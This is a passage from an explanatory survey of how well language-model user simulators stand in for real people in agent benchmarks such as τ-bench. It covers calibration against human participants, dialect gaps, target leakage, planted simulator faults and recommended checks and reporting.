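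The human success rate is also an imperfect standard because the participants were playing roles. Unlike real customers, who act on their own wishes, they could overlook a line of their instructions. The agent could then do everything a participant asked and still receive a reward of 0. Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations where it received a reward of 0. Some of these tasks may have had more than one acceptable outcome, while in others the participant may have forgotten a requirement. The automatic checker for careless role-play probably didn't catch every such mistake.

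### A second study with participants in four countries

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They were divided into nine groups by country, age and, in the United States, dialect, and most groups had about 40 people. Each participant completed four of 18 retail tasks from τ-bench with an agent based on GPT-4o.

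The researchers also ran all 115 retail tasks with four different simulators. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing the simulator alone moved the score by as much as 8.9 points, compared with the 15.2-point spread in UserProxyBench.

Seshadri and colleagues note that the benchmark may have been in Sonnet 4.5's training data, so world-knowledge leakage could have contributed, but they didn't test this. They chose GPT-4o as the simulator for the comparison with people because it was released before τ-bench.

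The researchers ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both customer and agent. They then selected 18 tasks, three at each possible level of success, from none of the five runs to all five. The average success rate with the simulated customer was therefore 50%. With participants in the United States, it was 45.2%, and the calibration error was 0.151.

| Tasks | Success with simulator | Success with US participants |
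|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 0% | 30.8% |
| Moderate | 60% | 39.0% |
| All 18 | 50.0% | 45.2% |

Testing with the simulator thus underestimated the agent's performance on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on the moderate ones. The overall figures imply that the agent also did worse with people than with the simulator at the other four levels, by about 10 points on average.

### How a simulator can be wrong in both directions

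A simulator tends to behave similarly each time, while people vary. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task when the customer objects to its first suggestion and fails otherwise. It will fail every time with a simulator that always accepts the suggestion, but if three in ten real customers object, it will succeed 30% of the time with real customers.

Suppose a task has four requirements, and the agent succeeds exactly when the customer mentions all four. If a simulated customer always mentions them all, the agent always succeeds. If real customers remember to mention each requirement 90% of the time, independently of the others, the agent succeeds with only about 66% of customers (0.9⁴).

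Failed conversations give some support to this explanation. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people, compared with 40.0% of those with simulated users. A developer who read only the simulated conversations would see fewer of the misunderstandings and half-finished requests that people introduce.

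The task selection also exaggerates the difference on the hardest tasks. An agent that succeeds on a task 30% of the time with a simulator has a 17% chance of failing all five runs (0.7⁵). Some tasks were therefore probably in the hardest group by chance, and new runs with the same simulator would have had some successes. A success rate of 0% also can't be an overestimate, so any error in this group has to be an underestimate.

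This doesn't explain the moderate tasks, where the success rate with people could have been higher or lower than 60%. But there were only three tasks at each level, so one unusual task could have had a large effect. Running the simulator again on the same 18 tasks, and comparing only the new runs with people, would remove the selection problem.

The two studies are broadly consistent. In both, the agent usually did better overall with simulated users than with real people. The overestimate was smaller in Seshadri and colleagues' study partly because a sixth of their tasks were ones where the simulator had never succeeded. The full set of retail tasks is easier on average, so underestimates on hard tasks would affect the overall result less. The studies also used different agents, and we can't tell from an overall success rate like Xuhui Zhou and colleagues' 63.6% whether the direction of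 the error changed with difficulty.

### Differences by dialect

Seshadri and colleagues compared white Americans who mostly speak Standard American English with Black Americans who mostly speak African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 0.117 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 0.203 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 0.130 |
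| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 0.189 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 0.189 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 0.156 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 0.176 |

The simulator's average success rate of 50.0% almost exactly matches the result for speakers of Standard American English, but only because errors on different tasks cancel out. For speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), it overestimates success by more than 10 percentage points.

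The difference between the two American groups remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It grew to 19 points among people aged 55 and over, a group that included only 22 AAVE speakers. Differences between countries were not significant.

The cause is unclear. The two American groups differed in race as well as dialect, but their messages were almost the same length (12.6 and 12.4 words) and contained polite words about equally often. The agent took the right action with the wrong details in 39.0% of tasks for AAVE speakers, compared with 25.2% for the other American group. It may have misunderstood AAVE speakers more often, or they may have given it different details.

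Giving the simulator a nationality did not reliably reduce calibration error. When the researchers added a typical first name and a city to the prompt, the error fell by 0.079 for India, rose by 0.086 for Kenya and barely changed for Nigeria.

### User profiles in tutoring and writing

In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) studied whether simulated and real users rate assistants similarly. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine assistants on maths problems or documents such as emails and stories. The participants rated the assistants from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the user on the same problems and topics, and also served as the judge that rated the assistants.

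With a plain prompt that let the simulator reason before replying, the correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. (A correlation of 1 means both sets ranked the results in the same order, and 0 means no relationship.) Adding a profile of each real user raised these correlations to 0.77 and 0.70.

The profiles could describe what a person understood or wanted, how they wrote and how they interacted with the assistant. In tutoring, profiles that described only interaction habits, such as message length and how often the person asked for clarification, worked best. Simulated users' messages averaged 89.5 words with the plain prompt and 23.5 with the profile, compared with 15.5 for real people. For documents, the full profile worked best, perhaps because the user has to supply much of the content.

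These gains may be smaller with new users, because GPT-4o wrote each profile from the same conversation the simulator then had to imitate, and the researchers chose the best of several versions using the same data. People also disagreed with one another. When two people worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, their ratings differed by more than one point in 55.9% of pairs.

Dou and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the real conversations, which shows how much of the disagreement came from the judge. Its ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for documents. Replacing the person with a simulator therefore lowered the correlation by 0.06 for tutoring and 0.19 for documents. For documents, the simulated conversations caused more of the disagreement than GPT-4o's judging did.

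### Reactions to a deliberately bad assistant

Companies often want to know how people will react to an assistant that behaves unlike any they have used before. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulators could predict this. The researchers built a helpful clothes-shopping assistant and a deliberately bad one that misread keywords, dwelt on irrelevant trivia and searched the catalogue poorly. In all, 897 people held 4,146 conversations without knowing in advance which assistant they would get.

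After each conversation, participants reviewed it and recorded how they had felt at each turn. Average satisfaction was 0.38 with the good assistant and 0.23 with the bad one, while frustration was 0.06 with the good assistant and 0.16 with the bad one. People also accepted fewer of the bad assistant's recommendations, but this difference could have been due to chance.

The researchers compared three simulators based on Google's Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, which told it to leave if it became too annoyed. The second also received three similar human conversations as examples at each turn. The researchers trained the third on human conversations. For the main test, the examples and training data came only from conversations with the good assistant, and the simulators then talked to the bad one.

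With a bad assistant, the two simulators that had learned from human conversations became more frustrated, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people did. The prompted simulator adapted less realistically. Examples of ordinary behaviour therefore helped the simulators react to an assistant unlike any in those examples, though the researchers tested only one kind of bad assistant.

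None of the simulators sounded fully human. A classifier trained to tell human conversations from simulated ones was right 99% of the time, and a simple program that only compared words and word pairs reached 92%. For testing a recommender, how a simulator sounds may matter less than how it reacts, because a simulator with unusual vocabulary can still reject the same products as a person would.

### Recommender scores and users' satisfaction

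*Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (Bernard and Balog, 2025) compares published scores with the opinions of real users. It uses 467 conversations between people and nine film recommenders, including versions of the KBRD, BARCOR, UniCRS and ChatGPT systems that Wang and colleagues had tested. Only 52% of users were satisfied with the best recommender, and 2% with the worst.

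Bernard and Balog measured agreement between rankings with *Kendall's tau*, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the eight recommenders with a published Recall@1, tau between the rankings by Recall@1 and by user satisfaction was 0.07. The two rankings agreed on the order of 15 of the 28 pairs and disagreed on 13, which is about what chance would produce.

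The ranking depends partly on the choice of test dialogues, which weakens this comparison. Half of the Recall@1 scores come from tests on ReDial and half from tests on OpenDialKG, where recommenders generally score higher. Leaked titles may have added to the problem, since Zhu and colleagues found that OpenDialKG's recorded openings often named the target, but Bernard and Balog didn't measure this.

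They also ran the recommenders with a simulator based on Mistral NeMo, a small language model. To avoid leakage, they gave it general requirements, such as a film from 2016 with Nicole Kidman, instead of a target. They scored each recommender by the number of recommendations accepted per turn. This score had a tau of 0.78 with user satisfaction when calculated from the human conversations, but only 0.366 when calculated from the simulated ones.

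Even that figure depends on the two versions of ChatGPT, which both the simulator and the real users ranked above the others. The simulator couldn't rank the remaining seven recommenders, putting 9 pairs in the same order as real users did and 11 in the opposite order, with one tie. Removing the target from the simulator's prompt prevents one kind of leakage, but doesn't by itself make the simulator's ranking match that of real users.

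### How much of the difference is leakage

None of these comparisons with people varied only the timing of disclosure, so they can't measure the effect of leakage directly, but they provide some evidence about early disclosure, politeness, patience and judging.

Simulators probably do disclose information earlier than people. The τ-bench figures suggest this, as does *TRACER* (2026), in which simulated customers based on Gemini and Doubao gave too much information at once in 78% to 87% of cases. Real customers tend to reveal it gradually. The same simulators lacked human imperfections, such as typos and unfinished sentences, in at least 94% of cases.

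It is less clear that early disclosure explains the agent's higher success rates. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the task instructions told users to open with their email address, so simulated users had no advantage in identifying themselves early. The simulated users' conversations were also about as long as people's, yet the calibration error was still 0.151.

Xuhui Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini more realistic by telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration after errors. They tested it on 50 tasks:

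| Measure | People | Ordinary prompt | Realistic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of words in first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulator disclosed information more gradually, but the agent's success rates with it moved further from those with real people. The prompt changed several behaviours at once, so the extra uncertainty or another change may have outweighed any benefit from more gradual disclosure.

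The effect of politeness on the agent's success is also uncertain. Seshadri and colleagues found polite words in 39.2% of simulated users' messages and 19.9% of people's. When they told the simulator to use such words sparingly, the agent's success rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, a difference of only three conversations across 18 tasks run five times each. Calibration improved for AAVE speakers and for participants in India and Kenya, but worsened for speakers of Standard American English and for participants in Nigeria.

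The best evidence on patience comes from *ConvApparel*, where the prompted simulator reacted less realistically to the bad assistant than the two simulators that had learned from people. Too much patience is a separate problem from leakage, because a simulated customer can wait to be asked for every fact and still tolerate far more mistakes than a real person would.

Lenient judging is also a separate problem from leakage. When GPT-5.1 rated the human conversations from τ-bench, it scored the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than the participants did on a three-level scale. It was also more positive about using the agent again, but slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded. Leakage can't explain these differences because no simulated user took part in the conversations. Lenient ratings also can't explain the agent's higher success rates, since τ-bench calculates those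 from the database and the agent's messages.

Judging a conversation is hard partly because only the user knows how it felt. In *ConvApparel*, a language model's satisfaction ratings correlated only weakly with what users reported (tau = 0.165). Human observers did no better (0.155), but the model and the observers agreed with each other much more often. Leniency towards all agents equally might not change their ranking, but favouring some agents would. Hengguang Zhou and colleagues found that four existing sets of simulator tests failed to detect such favouritism.

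*PRISM-X* (2026) has two conditions that can separate the effect of how a simulated user judges models from the effect of how it talks to them. In the first, the simulated user reads a real person's conversations with four models and ranks the models. In the second, it talks to the four models itself before ranking them. If its rankings match the person's only in the first condition, the simulated conversations probably caused the mismatch in the second.

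### Whether more capable models make better simulated users

So far, more capable models have not consistently simulated users more realistically. The table shows the User-Sim Index that Xuhui Zhou and colleagues measured for successive models from three companies.

| Family | Oldest | | | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 62.1 | GPT-4o: 71.2 | GPT-5: 72.4 | GPT-5.1: 73.5 |
| Claude | Claude 3 Haiku: 61.8 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 66.0 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 60.3 | Claude Opus 4: 59.2 |
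| Gemini | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 74.7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 61.9 | Gemini 3 Pro: 67.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 61.7 |

Only the GPT family improved steadily, and most of its gain came between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 69.5, higher than any of the Claude models. Newer models have since replaced those in the table, so the pattern may have changed. Dou and colleagues also found that the best simulator among five models depended on the task, with GPT-4o agreeing most closely with people on tutoring and Gemini 2.0 Flash on documents.

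A likely reason is that developers train these models to be good assistants. An assistant should be clear, complete and polite, while a customer may be terse and forget some of what they meant to ask. Training a model to be a better assistant doesn't necessarily make it better at simulating a customer.

Models trained specifically to play users can do better, even when they are small. Phan and colleagues found that their 4-billion-parameter model matched human conversations more closely than the frontier models they tested. Most of the advantage came from how it exchanged and paced information. GPT-5.5 already reproduced the users' personas almost perfectly, scoring 99.3 out of 100.

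Size does seem to help within this kind of training. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which introduced UserLM, reports that the 8-billion-parameter version beat the 1-billion-parameter one on every measure. It also found that UserLM spread its requests over several turns and rephrased them more like people do. Only 2.69% of UserLM's wording overlapped with its instructions, compared with 1.68% for people.

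But these skills may not carry over to another kind of test. On τ-bench, the same 8-billion-parameter UserLM gave 4.8 identifiers per message, compared with 2.6 for people, and had an index of only 62.0. The agent also succeeded less often with each of the four specially trained models than with people. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes lower scores with UserLM as a sign that realistic users expose weaknesses in assistants. Xuhui Zhou and colleagues explain the τ-bench results differently, saying that these models have trouble following the benchmark's complicated instructions.

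The clearest example is HumanLM, a simulator trained to express people's opinions. In *HumanLM* (2026), 111 people replied to Reddit posts and compared their replies with simulated ones based on their own profiles. They found that HumanLM often matched their opinions and tone. On τ-bench, however, its opinion model had the lowest index of all 31 simulators, at 46.9, and scored only 19.5 for information pattern.

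## Checking a simulator before trusting its scores

HumanLM's mixed results suggest that a simulator's performance elsewhere is a poor guide to how it will behave in a new test, so whoever builds the test has to check the simulator there. The table lists six checks, roughly in order of increasing effort.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search the transcripts for forbidden names and paraphrases | Target leakage and facts given too early | Knowledge that affects the simulator's judgements but not its words |
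| 2. Measure success before the user has spoken | Answers in the opening, the catalogue or the evaluated system's training | Anything the simulator gives away later |
| 3. Rerun the same cases without the suspect fact | How much a known leak changes the score | Leaks that nobody suspected |
| 4. Keep the evaluated system fixed and swap simulators | Results that depend on one simulator's habits | Faults that all the simulators share |
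| 5. Substitute invented items | World-knowledge leakage | Leaks from the prompt |
| 6. Compare a sample with human conversations | Differences in behaviour and success, whatever their source | The cause of the difference |

### Searching the transcripts

A simple text search finds the kind of leakage counted in *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems*, where items from the user's profile appear word for word. The search should cover recorded openings as well as the simulator's messages. It should also record who named each item first, because nothing has leaked if the recommender suggests *Police Academy* and the simulator repeats the title.

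This search would miss a paraphrase such as "the 1984 comedy about misfits who join the police". To find paraphrases, a researcher can give a second language model only the messages the simulator sent before the recommender's first question and ask it to name the film. Some correct answers will be lucky guesses at popular films. To estimate how many, the researcher can count how often the same answers match the targets of other conversations.

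In a customer-service test, the researcher can record when the agent asked for each hidden fact and when the simulator stated it. This is easy for a postcode but harder for a preference, which the simulator can express in many ways.

Reading a small sample of conversations is only weak evidence that leaks are rare. If a researcher finds no leaks in 50 conversations, the true rate could still be almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It takes about 300 conversations without a leak to lower that limit to 1%.

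### Success before the user has spoken

For the second check, the researcher gives the evaluated system only the opening of each conversation and scores its first answer. Suppose a recommender finds the target in 30 of 100 cases this way and in 50 after full conversations. The simulator's replies then account for a net gain of only 20 successes, so the raw score of 50 is a poor measure of how well the recommender draws out preferences.

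A high score at this stage may mean that the opening leaks the target, but the request may also just be specific, or the recommender may suggest the target film to everyone. Deleting titles from the openings and repeating the check helps separate these explanations. If the system still succeeds with no opening, it may be relying on popular items, or it may have learned the test cases in training.

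Customer-service agents need some reply before they can act, so the equivalent check uses a simulator that refuses to provide any information, as AppWorld-UL did.

### Rerunning the same cases

When the first two checks find a suspect fact, the researcher can measure its effect by running every case twice. Both runs use the same evaluated system, simulator model and settings, but one leaves out the fact. If the user must be able to supply the fact when asked, both versions of the user keep it, with one stating it at the start and the other waiting to be asked.

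Comparing success rates between finished conversations with and without leaks can give the wrong answer about the effect of leaks, though it takes less work. Even if leaks had no effect, they might happen more often in hard cases because those conversations last longer, and the conversations with leaks would then have a lower success rate.

| Cases | Successes with a leak | Successes without a leak |
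|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 9 of 10 | 81 of 90 |
| 100 hard | 15 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| All 200 | 24 of 60 (40%) | 96 of 140 (69%) |

Within each group, the success rate is the same with or without a leak. Yet the leak appears to lower success by 29 points overall, because most leaked conversations were hard cases. Jain and Sandhu also sorted conversations to get the small effect of early disclosure they reported, so differences in task difficulty could have distorted it.

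Sorting within a single task wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a system that does badly also gives the simulator more chances to leak.

*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related mistake in training simulators. In its example, a recommender offers one of two items. Customers buy the better one 80% of the time and the worse one 20%. Past recommenders offered both equally often, so half of the recorded conversations end in a purchase. A developer labels each conversation by its outcome and trains a simulator to act out the labels. A new recommender that always offers the better item would sell to 80% of real customers, but the simulator still buys only 50% of the time.

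The label depends on what the old recommender offered as well as on the customer. "Leaked" has a similar problem, since nobody can assign it until the conversation has ended. In a paired rerun, the researcher decides which version contains the fact before either conversation begins, so neither the difficulty of the case nor the system's behaviour can influence that choice.

Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose a recommender succeeds in 124 of 200 cases with the fact and in 100 without it, a difference of 12 points. It succeeds only with the fact in 34 cases and only without it in 10. Comparing the results case by case gives a 95% interval of about 6 to 18 points, while treating them as two unrelated sets of 200 gives about 2 to 22.

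The 10 cases that went the other way show that conversations vary by chance. Running the unchanged version twice shows how many results flip by chance alone. The researcher should also read some of the flipped cases, because a simulator that lacks a fact may invent one, as ToolSandbox's early simulator did with the doctor's appointment.

### Swapping simulators

The fourth check shows whether a result depends on the model playing the user. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a paper on training an open language model, tested four models as τ²-bench agents with three simulators. One agent, GLM-4.5-Air, scored 57.0 on retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 4 played the customer and 80.7 when Claude Sonnet 5 did. Every agent scored highest in every domain with Sonnet 5 as the simulator.

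Rankings often change less than scores. In the telecom domain, the four agents in *Rufus-Air* ranked in the same order with all three simulators. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), a test of assistants that offer help without waiting for a request, four assistants also ranked in the same order with three simulators. But the simulated user accepted 49.5% of Claude's proposals when Claude played the user and about 80% when either of the other models did.

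*TRACE Bench* (2026) reports identical rankings of six role-playing models with three simulators. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the simulators came from the same Qwen family and the researchers used only simulators that could follow the test's procedure reliably. Models next to each other in the ranking were also at least 1.9 points apart, so changing the simulator was less likely to reorder them.

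Rankings are less stable when scores are close or the simulators work differently. *UserSimCRS v2* (Bernard and Balog, 2025) compared five film recommenders using one agenda-based simulator and two prompt-based ones. On one dataset, the agenda-based simulator ranked the recommender IAI MovieBot last for user satisfaction, at 1.5 out of 5, while one of the prompt-based simulators ranked it first, at 2.5.

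A simulator may also favour a system built on the same model. *EIBench* (2026) tests how well models help users manage emotions. When Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro played the user, each gave a higher score to its own model. With those two models left out, the two simulators' rankings had a correlation of 0.93. Their correlations with a human ranking were lower, at 0.82 and 0.70, so two simulators can agree with each other more than either agrees with people.

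Before swapping simulators, a researcher needs to know how much the score varies between runs with the same simulator. Seshadri and colleagues ran each of their four simulators three times and found standard deviations between 1.2 and 3.5 points. The results for three of the simulators overlapped, so only the highest score clearly differed from the rest. They recommend reporting results for several simulators.

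The check can use just part of the benchmark. *HAS-Bench* (2026), which measures how much human participation helps an agent, ran one agent with four simulators on a representative subset of 60 tasks. Participation improved the results with all four.

Simulators that share a prompt also have the same access to the answer. Four different models could agree closely because the prompt gives all four the film's title. At least one version should therefore use a different design, such as a simulator without a target.

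### Substituting invented items

A researcher can test for world-knowledge leakage with the twin method, which compares the simulator's responses to real and invented items. In a film test, the researcher could give a real film's description an invented title and check whether the simulator accepts it as often as the original.

Lee and colleagues matched each invented name to a real one by letter patterns and number of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. They also searched Wikipedia, Wikidata and a database of academic work to check that the exact invented name didn't already exist. Across the full set of candidates, however, token counts still distinguished real names from invented ones slightly better than the limit the researchers had set.

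The paper suggests two improvements for anyone repeating the method. Using several invented twins for each real item would prevent one odd-sounding name from deciding the result, and screening the twins with models not used in the test would avoid discarding the most convincing ones. The paper also recommends examining each type of question separately, since positive and negative effects can cancel out in an average. A gap between a real item and its twins is a warning sign, but only ratings from people who don't know the item can show how large the gap should be.

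### Comparing a sample with people

The human comparison can be small if the tasks cover a range of difficulty. Seshadri and colleagues gave each participant two harder and two easier tasks, which they expected to take 35 to 40 minutes in total. But a small sample can reveal only large differences. If an agent succeeds with half of its users, 100 human conversations give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, and halving that margin takes almost 400 conversations. The margins are wider if a few people supply many of the conversations.

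The sample should include a poor system as well as a good one. Meshi and colleagues argue that a simulator can match people's average behaviour with a familiar assistant and still react unrealistically to a new one. If the simulator's results differ from people's, the earlier checks can help explain why.

### Ten planted faults

Researchers often replace some of these checks with automatic metrics of simulator quality. Hengguang Zhou and colleagues deliberately created faults to test whether such metrics detect them. They used real sessions in which people worked with AI agents on products such as web apps, games and documents. The median number of user messages was 7 in the shorter sessions and 26 in the longer ones.

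A language model first turned each session into a profile of the user's goal, requirements and manner. GPT-5.6-Terra then played that user with a new agent, starting from the real opening message and files. For each fault, the researchers reran the session with the same agent and opening but changed one part of the simulator's setup, so each faulty version had a matching control.

They applied four earlier sets of metrics:

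- **SimulatorArena**, from Dou and colleagues, rates writing style, interaction and the assistant's work.
- **VISTA** checks whether the simulated user's messages agree with the profile, knowledge and goal provided.
- **SWE-Together** checks whether the simulated user makes the real user's requests, and counts corrections and signs of frustration.
- **Sim2Real** is the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index, from Xuhui Zhou and colleagues.

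The table shows which faults the first three detected.

| Planted fault | What the simulated user does | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent favouritism | Excuses one agent's errors | No | No | No |
| Negative profile | Stays dissatisfied however well the agent works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approving broken work | Accepts results despite errors or missing parts | Yes | No | No |
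| Premature stop | Leaves after about half the real user's number of turns | No | No | Yes |
| Front-loading | States every requirement in the first two messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changed goal | Steers the agent towards a different product | No | Yes | No |
| Missing constraints | Has no list of firm requirements to enforce | No | No | Yes |
| Changed persona | Writes in a contrasting style | Yes | No | Yes |
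| Changed language | Switches language after the opening | Yes | Yes | No |
| Co-debugger | Diagnoses faults and suggests repairs for the agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six faults, and VISTA detected five. Sim2Real detected none, but the researchers could test it only on sets of 100 sessions, where its score varied widely by chance. They also tested the other three metrics on individual sessions, which gave those metrics an extra opportunity to detect faults.

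The standard for detection was generous, because a set of metrics passed if any one of its scores fell by more than chance would explain. SimulatorArena passed the test for detecting approval of broken work because its writing score fell slightly, even though its combined score rose.

Hengguang Zhou and colleagues then built their own metrics at three levels, and these detected all ten faults. The first level checks whether simulated users' reactions rank agents in the same order as real users' reactions do. The second compares patterns of behaviour across many users, and the third checks whether each simulated user keeps the real user's goal, constraints and persona.

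Ten out of ten is unsurprising, because the same researchers chose both the faults and the metrics and organised both around the same three levels. A fairer test would use faults chosen by someone else. Some effects were also small. Favouritism lowered the rank correlation by 0.04, and removing constraints lowered the relevant score in only about 60% of pairs, counting ties as half.

### Metrics that reward a fault

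A metric may score faulty simulators lower on average without reliably separating them from good ones. Hengguang Zhou and colleagues measured this separation with *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen good case scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one, counting ties as half. Suppose two good simulators score 80 and 60, and two faulty ones score 70 and 50. In three of the four possible pairings of a good simulator with a faulty one, the good one scores higher, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than chance, and 0 means every faulty case scores higher than every good one.

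When the researchers compared whole sets of sessions, the combined scores of SimulatorArena, VISTA and SWE-Together all had an AUROC of 0.00 for simulated users told to approve broken work. A developer who used any of these scores to choose a simulator would have chosen the one that accepted broken work.

SWE-Together got its result because it treats corrections and frustration as bad signs, and users who approved everything made about seven fewer corrections per session. An agent that had done good work would also receive fewer corrections, so the count can't distinguish good work from a user who approves everything.

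The researchers' own population score had a similar weakness. When 10% to 50% of the users approved broken work, its AUROC was between 0.26 and 0.37, so it usually rated the mixed sets above the good ones. For users who stopped too early, the AUROC fell to 0.02 when every session was faulty. The control simulator sent more messages than real users, so cutting its conversations short made the totals look more realistic.

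### Why rare leakage is hard to detect

Of the planted faults, front-loading is the closest to premature disclosure. The researchers replaced different shares of the control sessions with front-loaded ones and tested whether their best behavioural metric could tell the mixed sets from the control sets. They also set a pass mark that 5% of the mixed sets would reach and counted how many control sets reached it.

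| Share of faulty sessions | AUROC | Control sets that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.56 | 10% |
| 25% | 0.65 | 14% |
| 50% | 0.78 | 33% |
| 100% | 0.96 | 77% |

The metric separates the sets well when every user discloses too much, but does little better than chance when only one in ten does. Front-loading every session lowered the score by 6.8 points on average, so front-loading a tenth of them should lower it by roughly 0.7. Random samples vary by several points, which is much more than that. A normal population score is therefore not evidence that leakage is rare or absent.

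Checking individual sessions with general metrics didn't solve the problem. On the researchers' best metric for single sessions, the control scored better than its front-loaded version in only 53% of pairs. Two human raters did no better when they tried to identify the faulty session in each pair. With half credit for "unsure", their accuracy was 50% for front-loading and 56% across all ten faults.

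To find rare leakage, a researcher therefore has to look for particular facts at particular turns. A text search can find one forbidden title in a thousand conversations because it checks each conversation separately instead of averaging across them. The paired rerun can then show whether such leaks affect the score.

The researchers also found front-loading in unaltered simulators. In one real session, a person setting up a voice assistant asked for a female voice and accepted a Colombian one. After problems with it, they asked for a faster Mexican voice. The simulated user asked for a faster Mexican voice as soon as the choice of voice came up. Its profile came from the complete session, so it could contain preferences that the real user developed only later.

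A profile can even record an agent's choice as a user's requirement. Another user asked for speech software that would run on an ordinary processor. The original agent chose two programs, and the profile listed both as requirements. Anyone who builds simulated users from recorded sessions should check who introduced each fact and when.

### Who supplied the information

One of the researchers' population metrics, *information provenance*, addresses part of this problem. A language model lists the important pieces of information in each conversation, such as requirements, decisions and diagnoses of faults, and attributes each to the user or the agent. The metric compares the share that came from the user in simulated conversations with the share in real ones.

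Suppose users supply 60% of the information in simulation and 40% in reality. The odds that a piece of information comes from the user are 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5 in simulation and 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.67 in reality. The odds ratio is

1.5 ÷ 0.67 = 2.25

The score is 100 times the ratio or its inverse, whichever is smaller:

100 × (1 ÷ 2.25) = 44

If the two shares were equal, the score would be 100. If real users supplied 60% and simulated users 40%, the score would again be 44, but the simulator would be too reticent instead of too talkative. A published score should therefore include both shares. Reporting only the gap between them isn't enough, because shares of 95% and 75% also differ by 20 points but give a score of only 16.

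The metric also doesn't account for when the user gives information. A simulated user who supplied the right 40% of the information entirely in the first message would score 100. In practice, front-loading the information in every session lowered the score by about 17 points, perhaps because users who specified everything left the agent less to decide. A test of elicitation should also measure how much information the user gives before the agent's first question.

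### Six simulators compared

Hengguang Zhou and colleagues applied their three levels of metrics to six simulators, using 351 sessions from 348 people in 23 languages. Each score is out of 100.

| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Population behaviour | Individual users | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-based, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena, GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
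| Profile-based, GPT-5.6-Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile-based, GPT-5.6-Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

SimulatorArena ranked the agents most accurately, although another simulator behaved more like real users. Its lead was modest. The reported rank correlations imply that it put about 30 of the 36 possible pairs of the nine agents in the right order, compared with 26 for the simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5. The same language model labelled the reactions of both real and simulated users, so any bias it had could affect both rankings.

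One example shows why the ranking needs its own check. A simulated user asked two agents for a YouTube channel package that included a logo and a banner. One agent delivered both images, while the other only gave instructions for generating them with another program. The simulated user called both packages "perfect". Someone reading either conversation alone might find the user believable, but its feedback gave no reason to prefer the agent that delivered the images.

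### What a published result should state

Readers can't judge a simulated-user score without knowing how the researchers produced it. The table gives examples for an imaginary test of three film recommenders.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Simulator model and version | The exact model name, access date, temperature and reasoning setting |
| Prompt | The full text, including any sample dialogues |
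| Information access | The simulator has the genre and director but not the title, and may give each only when asked |
| Leak rate | The simulator identified the target too early in 6 of 300 conversations with A, 9 of 300 with B and 21 of 300 with C |
| Runs | Three runs of 100 cases for each recommender, with the variation between runs |
| Spread across simulators | A's success rate ranged from 41% to 52% with four simulators |
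| Rankings | A came first in every check, but B and C changed places with one simulator |

The version matters because a newer model from the same company can change the score as much as Claude Sonnet 5 did in *Rufus-Air*. Settings can also differ from what readers expect. Jain and Sandhu disclose that Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the customer without extended reasoning because their software didn't pass on that setting, while GPT-5.4-mini used a high level of reasoning.

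Researchers should report the leak rate separately for each evaluated system and describe how they looked for leaks. A text search for titles could give a rate of 2% but miss many paraphrases.

Rankings need the same detail. In *Rufus-Air*, the Rufus-Air model came first on retail tasks with all three simulators, but it led by only 0.2 points when Claude Sonnet 5 played the user. Saying only that the ranking "held" would be true but would hide how close the result was. Researchers should report the size of each lead, and treat two systems as tied if their order changes when the suspect fact is removed or another simulator plays the user.
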